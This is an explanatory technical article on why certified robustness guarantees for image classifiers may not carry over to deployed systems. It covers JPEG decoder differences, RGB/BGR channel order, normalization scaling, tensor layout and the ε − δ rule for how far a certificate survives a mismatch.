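# Image decoding, color channel order and tensor layout mismatches between verified and deployed vision models

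## What does a robustness certificate cover, and how does an image file become network input?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "tabby cat". Most current classifiers are neural networks, and for many of them a change too small for a person to see can change the label. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated distance of one particular input will change the label. The proof applies to an array of numbers, but cameras and websites deliver image files. Separate software, called the preparation code, converts each file into the array that the network reads. Programs often do this conversion differently, so a certificate for the array one program makes may not cover the array another makes from the same photograph.

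### Classifiers, distances and certificates

The array is a tensor, a block of numbers with a fixed shape. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a tensor of 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 numbers, with one value for red, green and blue at every pixel. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) defines an image classifier as a function from [0,1]^d to a list of scores, one per class, where d is the number of input values. The label f(x) is the class with the highest score, and the definition does not include files or color formats.

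Two ways of measuring the distance between tensors x and x′ dominate the field. The L∞ distance is the largest difference at any single position:

‖x − x′‖∞ = maxᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

The L2 distance adds up the squared differences over all positions and takes the square root:

‖x − x′‖₂ = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² )

L∞ and L2 distances behave very differently on images. An ordinary image file stores each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and one step on that scale is a level. After the code divides by 255, one level is 1/255, or about 0.004. If every value in a 32 × 32 color image changes by one level, the L∞ distance is 1/255 and the L2 distance is √3072/255, or about 0.22. For the same change in a 224 × 224 color image, the L∞ distance is still 1/255, but the L2 distance is about 1.52.

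Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, give the standard definition. A classifier f is ε-robust at x if

for every x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

A certificate is a proof of that statement for one x and one ε. The number ε is the radius, and the tensors x′ that satisfy the distance condition make up the certified region. A certificate is useful against both accidental changes and an attacker who searches for the worst possible change. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives sensor noise and uncleaned data as reasons to want one. Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate establishes only that a prediction is stable, so a network that is confidently wrong at x can have a valid certificate for the wrong answer.

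The region of all tensors within ε of a test input x₀ contains infinitely many points, so nobody can check them one at a time. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalization of neural networks in the proof language Lean, describes the usual alternative, which is to compute a lower and an upper bound on every class score that hold throughout the region. If the lower bound for the winning class is above the upper bounds for all the others, the label cannot change within the region. The simplest method replaces each input value with an interval and computes the resulting intervals layer by layer. For example, if a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, a score of 2a − b must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Real verifiers use tighter bounds and split hard cases into smaller ones.

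Randomized smoothing, another way to compute a radius, adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote over the resulting labels. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses the standard formula for its L2 radius, R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the size of the noise, p is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.84, R is about 0.25. The guarantee is probabilistic because p comes from a finite sample. A third approach is to build networks with a known Lipschitz constant L, which caps how fast the scores can change as the input changes. For L2 distance, the radius is the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2·L. All of these calculations start from an already prepared tensor x.

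### What a typical claim means

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports typical results. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, its method reaches a certified accuracy of 65.08% at an L∞ radius of 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network gives the correct class for every input within the given radius.

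A radius of 8/255 means that each of the 3,072 color values may independently move up or down by as much as 8 levels. A value of 120, for example, may become anything from 112 to 128. If every value in the original image is between 8 and 247, each has 17 possible whole-number settings. That makes 17^3072 distinct 8-bit images, and the certificate proves that the network gives them all the same label.

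Many claims use much smaller radii. Melis and colleagues certify at 1/255 on TinyImageNet, which has larger images and more classes. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark that uses the same radius for vision transformers, a newer type of network. This radius allows a change of at most one level.

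L2 radii need more care to interpret. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* measures certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.25, and *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports results at radii such as 0.75 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on ImageNet, the large photograph collection used to train most standard classifiers. Although these numbers are much larger than 8/255, they allow only small changes when the change is spread across the whole image. By the arithmetic above, 0.25 is barely enough for a one-level change everywhere in a 32 × 32 image, and 1.5 is just short of enough at 224 × 224. An L2 radius does allow a large change if it is confined to a few pixels.

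The radius also depends on the tensor's units. One traffic-sign benchmark in the VNN-COMP report uses L∞ radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. On a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 would include every possible image, so these radii only make sense for a network that reads raw values from 0 to 255.

### From photograph to tensor

Suppose the photograph is a JPEG file and the network is ResNet-50, a widely used classifier that the PyTorch project distributes with ready-trained weights.

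The code first reads the file's bytes and decodes them. JPEG compression cuts the image into blocks of 8 × 8 values and stores each block as 64 frequency coefficients, rounded to save space. The JPEG standard, ITU's *Information Technology* (1992), specifies the early part of decoding exactly. The decoder unpacks the coefficients without loss, then multiplies each one by a step size from a table that is normally stored in the file. The inverse DCT (IDCT) then turns the coefficients back into pixel values by summing cosine waves. The standard gives the ideal formula for this step but notes that no real implementation can represent its terms with perfect accuracy. Decoders have to do the conversion "with appropriate accuracy", and a companion document sets the tests. Because the standard sets a tolerance and leaves the arithmetic to the library, two conforming decoders may return slightly different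 pixels from the same file.

At this point the image usually consists of a brightness component, Y, and two color components, Cb and Cr. The core standard leaves the choice of color space to the application. Hamilton (1992), in *JPEG File Interchange Format*, filled the gap with a short specification, JFIF, which settles on YCbCr and gives the conversion. With b standing for Cb − 128 and r for Cr − 128, it comes to:

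R = Y + 1.402 r
G = Y − 0.34414 b − 0.71414 r
B = Y + 1.772 b

A pixel with Y = 120, Cb = 110 and Cr = 160 becomes R = 164.864, G = 103.342 and B = 88.104. An 8-bit image needs whole numbers, but Hamilton gives no rule for rounding, so code that rounds to the nearest number stores a red value of 165 and code that drops the fraction stores 164. Many files also store Cb and Cr at a lower resolution than Y (chroma subsampling), and the decoder has to scale them back to full size before converting to RGB. JFIF specifies where the color samples sit relative to the brightness samples but not how to fill in the values between them.

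The library then stores the three colors in memory in an order that no standard specifies. OpenCV, a popular image library, loads color files as blue, green, red (BGR) by default. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (Li, Dakkak and colleagues, 2019) traces the BGR convention in the older Caffe framework to OpenCV, while TensorFlow and PyTorch use red, green, blue (RGB). The correct order for a network is the one used in its training.

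Next the code brings the image to the network's input size. For the original ResNet-50 weights, PyTorch specifies resizing to 256 with bilinear interpolation, then cropping the central 224 × 224 pixels. Resizing methods also vary between libraries, so a comparison of any other step must keep the resizing the same.

Scaling and normalization follow. Scaling divides each value by 255. Normalization subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, separately for each color, so that typical inputs center on zero:

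z = (v/255 − mean) / std

The ResNet-50 means are 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 for red, green and blue, and the standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. A red level of 200 becomes 0.784 after scaling and about 1.31 after normalization. Other networks expect different inputs. *ML-EXRAY* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021), a study of networks on phones and other small devices, lists some common formats, including RGB values between −1 and 1 for MobileNet, values between 0 and 1 for DenseNet, and BGR for VGG. Li and colleagues got visibly different inputs depending on whether they normalized before or after converting whole-number bytes to decimals.

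Normalization also rescales the radius. Eight levels are 8/255 ≈ 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale, but about 0.137 in the normalized red channel and 0.140 in the green. If someone applies ε = 8/255 directly to the normalized tensor, the certificate covers less than two color levels. Some developers avoid the problem by making normalization the first layer of the network, so that the proof covers it.

Last, the code arranges the numbers in a layout, which is also a software convention. In the NCHW layout (batch, channel, height, width), all the red values come first, then all the green, then all the blue. In NHWC, the channel axis comes last, so the three color values of each pixel are adjacent. PyTorch's ResNet-50 takes NCHW, while Li and colleagues used a TensorFlow network trained on NHWC.

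The standards cover decoding the file, within a tolerance, and the color formula. Every later step is specific to the trained network, and users have to learn it from the documentation or the original code. According to PyTorch's guide to its pre-trained models, on preparing images, "There is no standard way to do this", because the right preparation depends on how each model was trained.

### Training, verification and serving

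A network used in a product usually passes through three programs. The training program reads many thousands of images and adjusts the weights. The verification program computes certificates. The serving program runs on a server, phone or vehicle and classifies new images. The three programs may well have different authors and be written in different programming languages, and each has to get its input tensors from some source.

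In VNN-COMP, the annual contest for neural network verification tools, each tool receives a network in ONNX format, a specification in VNN-LIB format, and a time limit, but no image file. For a robustness problem, the specification describes a box of allowed input values and the outputs that would count as a violation. The proposers of the traffic-sign benchmark picked three test images for each of three networks and wrote one specification per image for each of five radii, 45 files in all. The input values in those files already reflect how the proposers' script decoded and arranged the images.

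The organizers, Ladner and colleagues, check every claimed counterexample with one fixed version of the software that runs the network, because small numerical differences between implementations can change the result in a borderline case. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a proof about the ideal network can fail for the deployed one, since real hardware rounds its results and may add numbers in a different order. A proof that accounted for these arithmetic differences would still not cover the code that prepares the input.

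Developers commonly write this code again for the deployed model. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, an Android app takes a frame from the camera, extracts the colors from a byte array, resizes the result and converts it to the number format the network takes. Its developers are trying to reproduce the training program's steps exactly, "with no easy way to check that they're doing it correctly". Even programs that use the same library can decode an image differently. In the support thread *OpenCV reads image differently based on installation (pip vs conda)*, a user found that two installations of OpenCV produced different pixels from the same file because they came with different JPEG decoders.

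The certificate covers only the tensor given to the verifier and its neighbors within ε. If the serving program makes a slightly different tensor from the same photograph, the proof still applies when that tensor falls inside the certified region and the rest of the network is unchanged. Outside the region, the certificate does not establish whether the label stays the same.

### Silent mismatches

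Some preparation mistakes stop the program with an error. ResNet-50's first layer has weights for three color channels, so an image with a fourth channel for transparency causes a shape error. Li and colleagues note that model authors usually report the input dimensions, since the network does not run without the right ones.

A silent mismatch is a difference in preparation code that raises no error and still yields a plausible prediction. Swapping red and blue is the obvious case, because the tensor keeps its shape, number type and range of values, and nothing in it marks which channel is which. A wrong range also raises no error. Qiu and colleagues describe a network that takes values from −1 to 1 but is given values from 0 to 1. The effect is like feeding it a washed-out photograph, and it still recognizes things, but much less accurately. Qiu and colleagues report that engineers can need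 weeks or even months to track down such faults, often by logging intermediate values by hand and comparing them with those from a pipeline known to be correct.

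## When does a certificate survive a change in image preparation?

Suppose the verification program turns a photograph into a tensor v, and the serving program turns the same photograph into a different tensor s. The verifier has proved that the network f gives the same label to every tensor within ε of v. The distance between v and s, in the same norm as ε, is the preparation difference δ. If δ is at most ε, the proof still covers s and every tensor within ε − δ of it.

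### The ε − δ rule

Take any tensor y within ε − δ of s. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance from y to v is no longer than the route through s:

‖y − v‖ ≤ ‖y − s‖ + ‖s − v‖ ≤ (ε − δ) + δ = ε

So y lies in the certified region around v, and f(y) = f(v). The same holds for s itself. The served tensor therefore has a certificate of its own, with radius ε − δ, and nobody has to run the verifier again. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, propose this rule for inputs that they round to a fixed grid before certifying. On a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and a grid spacing of 1/1000, rounding moves each value by at most 1/2000, so the L2 radius shrinks by at most √3072/2000 ≈ 0.028. (The paper prints 0.055, which is twice what its own formula gives.)

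In the worst case, the certified radius shrinks by δ. The nearest tensor with a different label could be up to δ farther from s than from v, and running the verifier on s might give a radius larger than ε − δ. But someone who knows only ε and δ can't guarantee a larger radius, because the nearest tensor with a different label may lie just outside the certified region, on the same side as s.

For L∞ certificates the region is a box, and ε − δ understates how far some values can still move within it. Suppose ε is 8 levels and one red value is 3 levels higher in s than in v. That value can rise by 5 more levels or fall by 11 without leaving the box. Values on which the two programs agree can still move by 8 levels either way. The radius drops to 5 only because it has to hold at every position.

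If δ is larger than ε, s is outside the certified region and the certificate gives no information about it. The network may still classify s correctly, quite possibly by a wide margin. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), the source of the standard smoothing radius, proves that for any positive τ, however small, there is a smoothed classifier whose label at some input stays the same under perturbations of any size, although the formula certifies a radius of only τ. The verification contest rules described by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* treat "unknown" as a separate result from "violated", and a served tensor outside the region should be counted as unknown. Finding out whether the label is wrong requires running the network on s.

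When δ equals ε, the proof still guarantees the label of s but leaves no certified radius around it. The contest's vision-transformer benchmark has a radius of 1/255, so a preparation difference of one pixel level would reduce the remaining radius to zero.

### The rule in color levels

The table applies the rule to cases where the largest difference in any single value is 1, 3 or 35 levels. The normalized figures are based on dividing by 0.229, the standard deviation for red in ResNet-50's preparation.

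| δ in levels | δ on the 0–1 scale | δ after normalization | Radius left from ε = 2/255 | Radius left from ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0039 | 0.0171 | 1/255 (0.0171 normalized) | 7/255 (0.1199 normalized) |
| 3 | 0.0118 | 0.0514 | outside the region | 5/255 (0.0856 normalized) |
| 35 | 0.1373 | 0.5994 | outside the region | outside the region |

Dividing by 0.229 makes every distance, including the radius, about 4.4 times larger, so it doesn't change whether s is inside the region. Subtracting the mean has no effect because it cancels out of any difference. But comparing a difference on one scale with a radius on the other gives wrong answers. A 3-level difference is 0.0118 on the 0–1 scale, and a radius of 2/255 becomes 0.0342 after normalization. Comparing these two numbers makes the certificate appear to cover the served image, which is actually one level outside the radius.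 Conversely, comparing a one-level difference of 0.0171 after normalization with a radius of 0.0078 before it makes a valid certificate appear not to cover the image.

*Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches* (2022) shows how much the point at which a perturbation is applied can distort a robustness measurement. Some of the networks tested standardize their input, which makes a perturbation about four times larger before it reaches the first layer. When the researchers applied a perturbation of the same nominal size after standardization instead of before it, those networks appeared much more robust.

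The general conversion uses a Lipschitz constant L. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) states that, for feature maps, a radius ρ certified after a map becomes ρ/L before it, provided L is independently justified. For ResNet-50's normalization, L is 1/0.224 ≈ 4.46, because green has the smallest standard deviation, 0.224. A radius of 0.1 on the normalized tensor therefore guarantees a radius of 0.0224 in the original pixels, or 5.7 8-bit levels.

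### Average differences and worst differences

Comparisons of image decoders often report PSNR, a measure of average pixel difference in decibels. For an L2 certificate this is enough to compute δ. With n values on the 0–1 scale, the mean squared error is ‖v − s‖₂²/n, and PSNR is −10 · log₁₀ of that error. Solving for the distance gives

‖v − s‖₂ = √n · 10^(−PSNR/20)

At 40 dB, a difference that few people would notice in a photograph, the L2 distance is 0.55 for a 32 × 32 color image and 3.88 for the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image. Both distances are large compared with the radii in current use. *LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on billion-parameter certified networks, compares methods on CIFAR-10 at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42). Two preparations of a CIFAR-10 image must agree to at least 51.9 dB to stay within the smallest of these radii, and to at least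 42.3 dB to stay within the largest. A radius of 1.5 on a 224 × 224 image requires 48.3 dB.

The formula works for the PSNR of a single image, not for an average over several. Suppose two decoders agree to 60 dB on one 224 × 224 photograph and to 40 dB on another. The average is 50 dB, which converts to a distance of 1.23 and seems to put both photographs inside a radius of 1.5. The actual distances are 0.39 and 3.88, so only the first is inside. PSNR figures for brightness alone, which are common in work on compression, can't be converted either, because they leave out the color differences.

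PSNR is close to useless for checking whether an L∞ certificate still holds. If a single value in a 224 × 224 RGB image went from 0 to 255, the PSNR would still be 51.8 dB. Less extreme cases are misleading too. If two programs' outputs differed in only 100 values, by 35 levels each, the mean difference would be 0.02 levels and the PSNR 49.0 dB, but the change would be more than four times an L∞ radius of 8/255. If every value differed by one level instead, the mean difference would be about 40 times larger and the PSNR slightly worse, at 48.1 dB, yet the change would stay within a radius of 2/255.

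An L2 certificate with a radius of 1.5 gives the opposite result. It covers the 100 large differences, which have an L2 distance of 1.37, but not the one-level change, which has a distance of 1.52. Anyone checking a certificate therefore needs δ for each image, measured in the certificate's norm. This matters in practice because decoders that upsample the color components differently disagree mostly at sharp color edges, which may take up very little of the picture.

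### Swapped channels and permuted inputs

Let P be the operation that exchanges the red and blue values at every pixel. P moves numbers to new positions without changing them, so for any two images x and y,

‖P(x) − P(y)‖ = ‖x − y‖

in both L∞ and L2. It's tempting to conclude that a certificate survives a channel swap, since all distances between images stay the same. But the ε − δ rule depends on how far each image is from its own swapped version, and for most color photographs that is very far. In L∞ the distance is the largest gap between red and blue at any pixel. A single pixel with red at 165 and blue at 88 makes δ at least 77 levels. In L2, a gap of just 20 levels at every pixel of a 224 × 224 image gives a δ of 24.8. Only an image with equal red and blue throughout, such as a gray one, stays where it was.

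The proof carries over to a different network, g(z) = f(P(z)), which is f with the first-layer weights for red and blue exchanged. Swapping twice restores the original order, so g(P(v)) = f(v), and g gives that same label to every tensor within ε of P(v). The serving program, however, feeds P(v) to f. If a developer had swapped the weights along with the data, the certificate would hold at the swapped image with its full radius.

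The argument works for any permutation, including the change from NCHW to NHWC. The certified radius stays the same if a converter rearranges the data and changes how the network reads it to match. If code instead passes the same block of memory under the wrong layout, the network receives a scrambled image, which is usually far outside any certified region.

If the swap happens before normalization, the code normalizes blue values with the red mean and standard deviation, and red values with the blue mean and standard deviation. The result is no longer an exact permutation of the correct tensor, and distances within those two channels change by about 2%.

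### Which of the three programs differs

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the deployed system as u∘f∘e, where e turns a real-world object into a vector, f is the network, and u turns the output vector into an answer. Normalization and resizing belong to e. A verifier proves a property of f, and extending that result to u∘f∘e requires a separate lemma. They call the difficulty of stating and proving properties across that boundary the embedding gap. As of early 2025, they knew of only one specification language, Vehicle, that tried to let users include e and u.

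Training, verification and serving can each have their own version of e, and the consequences depend on which one is out of step.

If only serving prepares images differently, the network was trained and verified on tensors that the product never makes. The certificate carries over with radius ε − δ for images where δ is small enough. The network may also be less accurate in service than in testing, because its inputs differ from its training data. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a measured accuracy difference of 6% across whole image pipelines, although that figure includes the effects of camera noise and image processing as well as software differences.

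If only verification prepares images differently, the deployed network still runs on the inputs it was trained for, and testing the product would show nothing wrong. The error is in the published robustness figures. *TorchLean* warns of this problem for the network itself. A model may change at any step as it passes from PyTorch through an exporter and the ONNX format to a verifier, so that "a property can be proved about one object while the deployed system executes another". The same can happen to the image. The ε − δ rule applies here too, and the certified accuracy could be too high or too low. One warning sign is lower accuracy on the verifier's unperturbed tensors than the network's developers reported.

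If only training prepares images differently, verification and serving produce the same tensor, so δ is zero and the proof is valid for the deployed system. That system may still perform poorly, because a network trained on RGB images but verified and served on BGR images can have valid certificates for wrong labels. This would show up in certified accuracy but not in the certified radius of an individual image.

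Whether a certificate still holds always depends on the distance between the verification and serving tensors. A difference between the training and serving tensors affects accuracy, and no certified radius compensates for it.

### Where the attacker acts

So far, s has been the tensor from an unaltered photograph. When there is an attacker, whether the certificate survives depends on what the attacker can change. *FAdeML* (2018), a study of noise filters placed in front of networks, distinguishes between attackers who alter the scene before the camera records it, those who alter the recorded data, and those who alter the filter's output just before it reaches the network. With image files, the attacker's main targets are the file, the decoded pixels and the final tensor.

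*Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) considers an attacker who changes the pixels of an image x before a preprocessing function T passes it to a network F. The attacker looks for an image z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε and F(T(z)) ≠ F(T(x)). Here ε limits the change to the image before preprocessing, whereas a standard certificate covers changes to the preprocessed input T(x).

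*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego et al., 2026) studies a network at CERN that reads beam-loss signals. The preparation code shifts and scales each window of data to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then pads it with zeros. An attack on the prepared input can add a constant or alter the padding, neither of which a real signal could produce. Fink and colleagues therefore put the preparation code in front of the network as an extra layer and attacked the original signal. They settled for attacks instead of proofs because scaling that depends on the data requires special support from each verifier. ResNet-50's normalization is easier to handle because its means and standard deviations are fixed.

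The choice of δ depends on whether the attacker acts before or after the step where the two programs differ. Suppose the programs differ only in their JPEG decoders. An attacker inside the serving program who changes the decoded pixels by at most r acts after decoding and so cannot affect the difference between the decoders' outputs. The δ measured on the clean photograph is therefore enough, and the certificate holds if r + δ ≤ ε, with all three in the same units.

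An attacker who alters the file acts before the disagreement and can make it worse. Write V(u) and S(u) for the tensors that the verification and serving programs make from a file u. The attacker submits u′ instead, chosen so that V(u′) is within r of V(u). The network receives S(u′), and

‖S(u′) − V(u)‖ ≤ ‖S(u′) − V(u′)‖ + ‖V(u′) − V(u)‖ ≤ δ(u′) + r

Here δ is measured on the altered file. The certificate holds against every allowed file only if r plus the largest δ(u′) among them is at most ε. Suppose ε is 8 levels and r is 4. If the decoders disagree by 1 level on the clean photograph, but the attacker can add fine color detail that raises the disagreement to 6, the total rises from 5 to 10 and the proof no longer applies. Measuring δ on thousands of ordinary photographs wouldn't rule this out, because none of them was made to increase the disagreement. Running the same decoder in both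 programs would rule it out, because δ would then be zero for every file.

A bound on how far apart the serving code can push two nearby inputs might make the search over files unnecessary. Linear steps have such a bound. In JPEG's color conversion, blue is Y + 1.772 (Cb − 128), so a one-level change in both Y and Cb can move blue by 2.772 levels, and an RGB radius of 8 levels shrinks to about 2.9 levels in YCbCr. Rounding to whole numbers has no Lipschitz bound, because a tiny change can alter which level a value rounds to, so it needs a separate allowance. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) makes one in its certificates for gamma correction, a type of brightness adjustment, by including the conversion errors from storing colors with limited precision.

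*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) handles rounding inside the network in much the same way. It uses the Lipschitz constant of the ideal network and adds a separate bound on how far the real outputs can differ from the ideal ones. That bound has to hold at every input within ε of the certified one. Murray's experiments show why a few reassuring measurements cannot replace this bound. On three ordinary networks, a search among 8-bit images found no false certificates at the usual radii. Murray then added a huge constant inside each network and subtracted it again in the next layer, which makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic but greatly magnifies rounding errors. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and a formally verified certifier kept issuing certificates as before. For the CIFAR-10 network, 370 of those certificates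 (7.9%) were false.

### Arithmetic inside the network

The ε − δ rule assumes that the original certificate is true of the network that actually runs. Szász and colleagues argue that current verifiers don't establish this. They start with the theoretical network f(x; θ), computed with exact real numbers and parameters θ. To simplify the notation, they rewrite its outputs as the winning class's score minus each of the other scores, so that the label is right when no output is negative. The theoretical verification problem is to prove

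f(x; θ) ≥ 0 for every x within ε of x*

where x* is the input to certify. The deployed network is a separate object, r(x; θ, E). E stands for the whole computing environment, including the number format, the hardware, software optimizations and the order of operations. That order can vary between runs, so r returns the set of all outputs that have a nonzero chance of occurring. The deployed verification problem is to prove

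z ≥ 0 for every x within ε of x* that the environment can represent, and every z in r(x; θ, E)

The order of operations matters because floating-point addition is not associative. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that misbehave only under a particular precision or order of operations, and every verifier they tested missed at least some of them. They don't offer a verifier that works for networks as deployed, and they expect any practical one to need strong assumptions about the environment, such as a fixed order of operations.

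Their argument is about arithmetic inside the network. In both problems, x* is already a tensor and E does not include the code that made it from a file, so their results are not evidence about image decoders. Covering that code would require proving z ≥ 0 for every file u′ that an attacker may submit and every z in r(S(u′); θ, E).

Murray found false certificates in ordinary 32-bit networks only at L2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. Changing one color value by one level moves the image an L2 distance of 0.0039, about 2,000 times the largest of those radii.

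A small difference in image preparation can still cause a wrong label if the network was built to exploit rounding. Voráček and Hein constructed a smoothed classifier for which the standard procedure certifies an L2 radius of about 3.8 around a CIFAR-10 image. The label changes if 512 of the image's 3,072 values go up by one level, a distance of less than 0.09. Two decoders that round differently could plausibly disagree by that much, and the ε − δ rule would wrongly give a remaining radius of 3.7. Voráček and Hein also give a corrected smoothing procedure for 8-bit images, which takes almost no extra time. On one ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it certified 59.0% of 500 test images at a radius of 0.25, compared with 59.2% for the standard procedure.

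## Why do two JPEG decoders return different pixels from one file?

Two working JPEG decoders recover the same stored numbers from the same file but can convert them to pixels differently. The inverse DCT uses cosines that computers can only approximate, and each decoder's developer chooses how to enlarge the color components and round the final colors. If the brightness and color components each differ by at most one level, the RGB values can differ by up to three. A certificate with a radius of 8/255 would cover that difference, but one with a radius of 2/255 might not.

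### From stored coefficients to pixels

Entropy decoding comes first. The encoder has packed the rounded frequency coefficients into a stream of bits, usually with Huffman codes, which are short for common values and long for rare ones. Unpacking loses nothing, so every correct decoder gets the same whole numbers. Dequantization is exact as well. The JPEG standard, CCITT's *Rec. T.81* (1992) (CCITT was then the name of ITU's standards arm), defines it as one multiplication per coefficient:

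R(u,v) = k(u,v) × Q(u,v)

Here k is the stored coefficient, Q is the step size from the quantization table, and u and v are the horizontal and vertical frequencies, each from 0 to 7. A stored coefficient of 5 with a step size of 4 becomes 20 in any decoder.

The inverse DCT then computes the value at column x and row y of the 8 × 8 block:

s(x,y) = ¼ Σᵤ Σᵥ C(u) C(v) R(u,v) cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] cos[(2y+1)vπ/16]

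Both sums run from 0 to 7. C(0) is 1/√2, and C is 1 for every other frequency. The encoder subtracted 128 from each value before compressing, so the decoder adds 128 back. It then limits the result to the range 0 to 255.

Two decoders can return different pixels for even the simplest block. Suppose R(0,0) is 20 and the other 63 coefficients are zero. Both cosines equal 1, so the transform gives ¼ × ½ × 20 = 2.5 for every pixel, and adding 128 gives 130.5. A decoder that rounds halves up returns 131 for the whole block, while one that drops the fraction returns 130.

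Other blocks need the cosines themselves, and decoders store approximations of them. Many decoders use the constant √2·cos(6π/16), which is about 0.541196. With 13 binary digits after the point it becomes 4433/8192, or 0.541138, and with only 8 it becomes 139/256, or 0.542969. Such errors usually shift a pixel by a small fraction of a level, which changes the rounded pixel only if the ideal value is close to a rounding boundary. If two decoders' unrounded values are less than one level apart, their rounded values differ by at most one.

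The developers of Go, a programming language with its own JPEG decoder, note in their test code that a JPEG image has no single definitive decoding, even before color conversion. Their test therefore accepts small differences between implementations, and fails only if a value differs by more than a set tolerance or if too many differences come close to that tolerance.

The decoder next enlarges any Cb and Cr components stored at reduced resolution, which can cause much larger differences than rounding does.

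Color conversion can then magnify small differences from earlier steps. Suppose one decoder has Y = 120 and Cb = 148 for a pixel, and another has Y = 121 and Cb = 149. With the JFIF formula, the first gets a blue value of 120 + 1.772 × (148 − 128) = 155.44 and stores 155. The second gets 158.21 and stores 158, so one-level differences in Y and Cb produce a three-level difference in blue.

Decoders can also differ in when they round. If the inverse DCT gives Y = 120.45 and Cb = 148.45, rounding both before converting to RGB gives a blue value of 155, as above, while keeping the fractions until the end gives 156.69, which rounds to 157.

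Clipping can have a larger effect. An inverse DCT often overshoots near a sharp edge. Suppose it gives a brightness of 262 where Cr is 108. A decoder that follows CCITT first limits the brightness to 255 and gets a red value of 255 − 28.04, which rounds to 227. A decoder that clipped only the final colors would get 262 − 28.04 and store 234, seven levels higher. But clipping removes any difference when the two decoders' values are both above 255 or both below 0.

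### What accuracy the standard requires

The numerical tolerance is in the companion document on compliance testing, ITU Recommendation T.83 (1994), which is still in force. *Accuracy requirements standardization for 8x8 IDCT* (Sullivan, 2005) lists several video standards, including MPEG-2 and H.263, that also allow any sufficiently accurate approximation of the inverse DCT.

The compliance test measures errors in frequency coefficients and sets no limit on the error in any single pixel. A tester decodes a supplied file, applies a forward DCT in 64-bit arithmetic to the decoded pixels, quantizes the result and compares it with reference coefficients. The decoder passes if every quantized coefficient is within one quantization step of its reference. The decoder reference files that ITU distributes for DCT-based JPEG therefore contain coefficients instead of pixels.

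How much an error of one step changes the pixels depends on the step size. If the step size is 16, an error of one step in R(0,0) moves all 64 pixels of the block by 16/8 = 2 levels, and the same error in another coefficient can move some pixels by as much as 3.8 levels. Errors in several coefficients can add up, and two decoders may err in opposite directions, so both could pass the test and still differ by more than a radius of 2/255. Good decoders are usually much closer than that, but conformance doesn't guarantee it.

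The result also depends on the quantization tables used in the test. ITU chose tables that require moderate accuracy, which it judged sufficient for many applications, and it warns that a pass is weak evidence of how a decoder performs with finer tables. Encoders use finer tables for high-quality photographs so that they round the coefficients less. An industry that needs more accuracy can define its own test with finer tables. ITU also cautions that its tests are not exhaustive, so passing them doesn't guarantee that two independently written programs will work together in every case.

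### islow, ifast and float

*Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that the inverse DCT takes up most of the computing time in decoding, which gives developers a reason to look for shortcuts. Both libjpeg, the original free JPEG library, and libjpeg-turbo, a faster version of it, include three methods for computing the inverse DCT.

The first, islow, uses whole-number arithmetic. Lane, Vollbeding and Commander call it "slow-but-accurate" in its source file, *jidctint.c*. The method transforms the eight columns of a block and then the eight rows, using 12 multiplications per column or row. No value goes through more than one multiplication in a pass, so rounding errors don't build up.

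The second method, ifast, also uses whole numbers but needs only 5 multiplications per row or column. It merges the remaining multiplications into the quantization table, so the decoder does them during dequantization. The merged step sizes are no longer whole numbers, and the code has to round them. For one row of frequencies, the extra factor is about 1.387. If the code keeps two binary digits after the point, a step size of 20 becomes 27.75 instead of 27.74, which is harmless. A step size of 1 becomes 1.5 instead of 1.387, an error of 8%. High-quality files typically have small step sizes, so ifast is least accurate on them.

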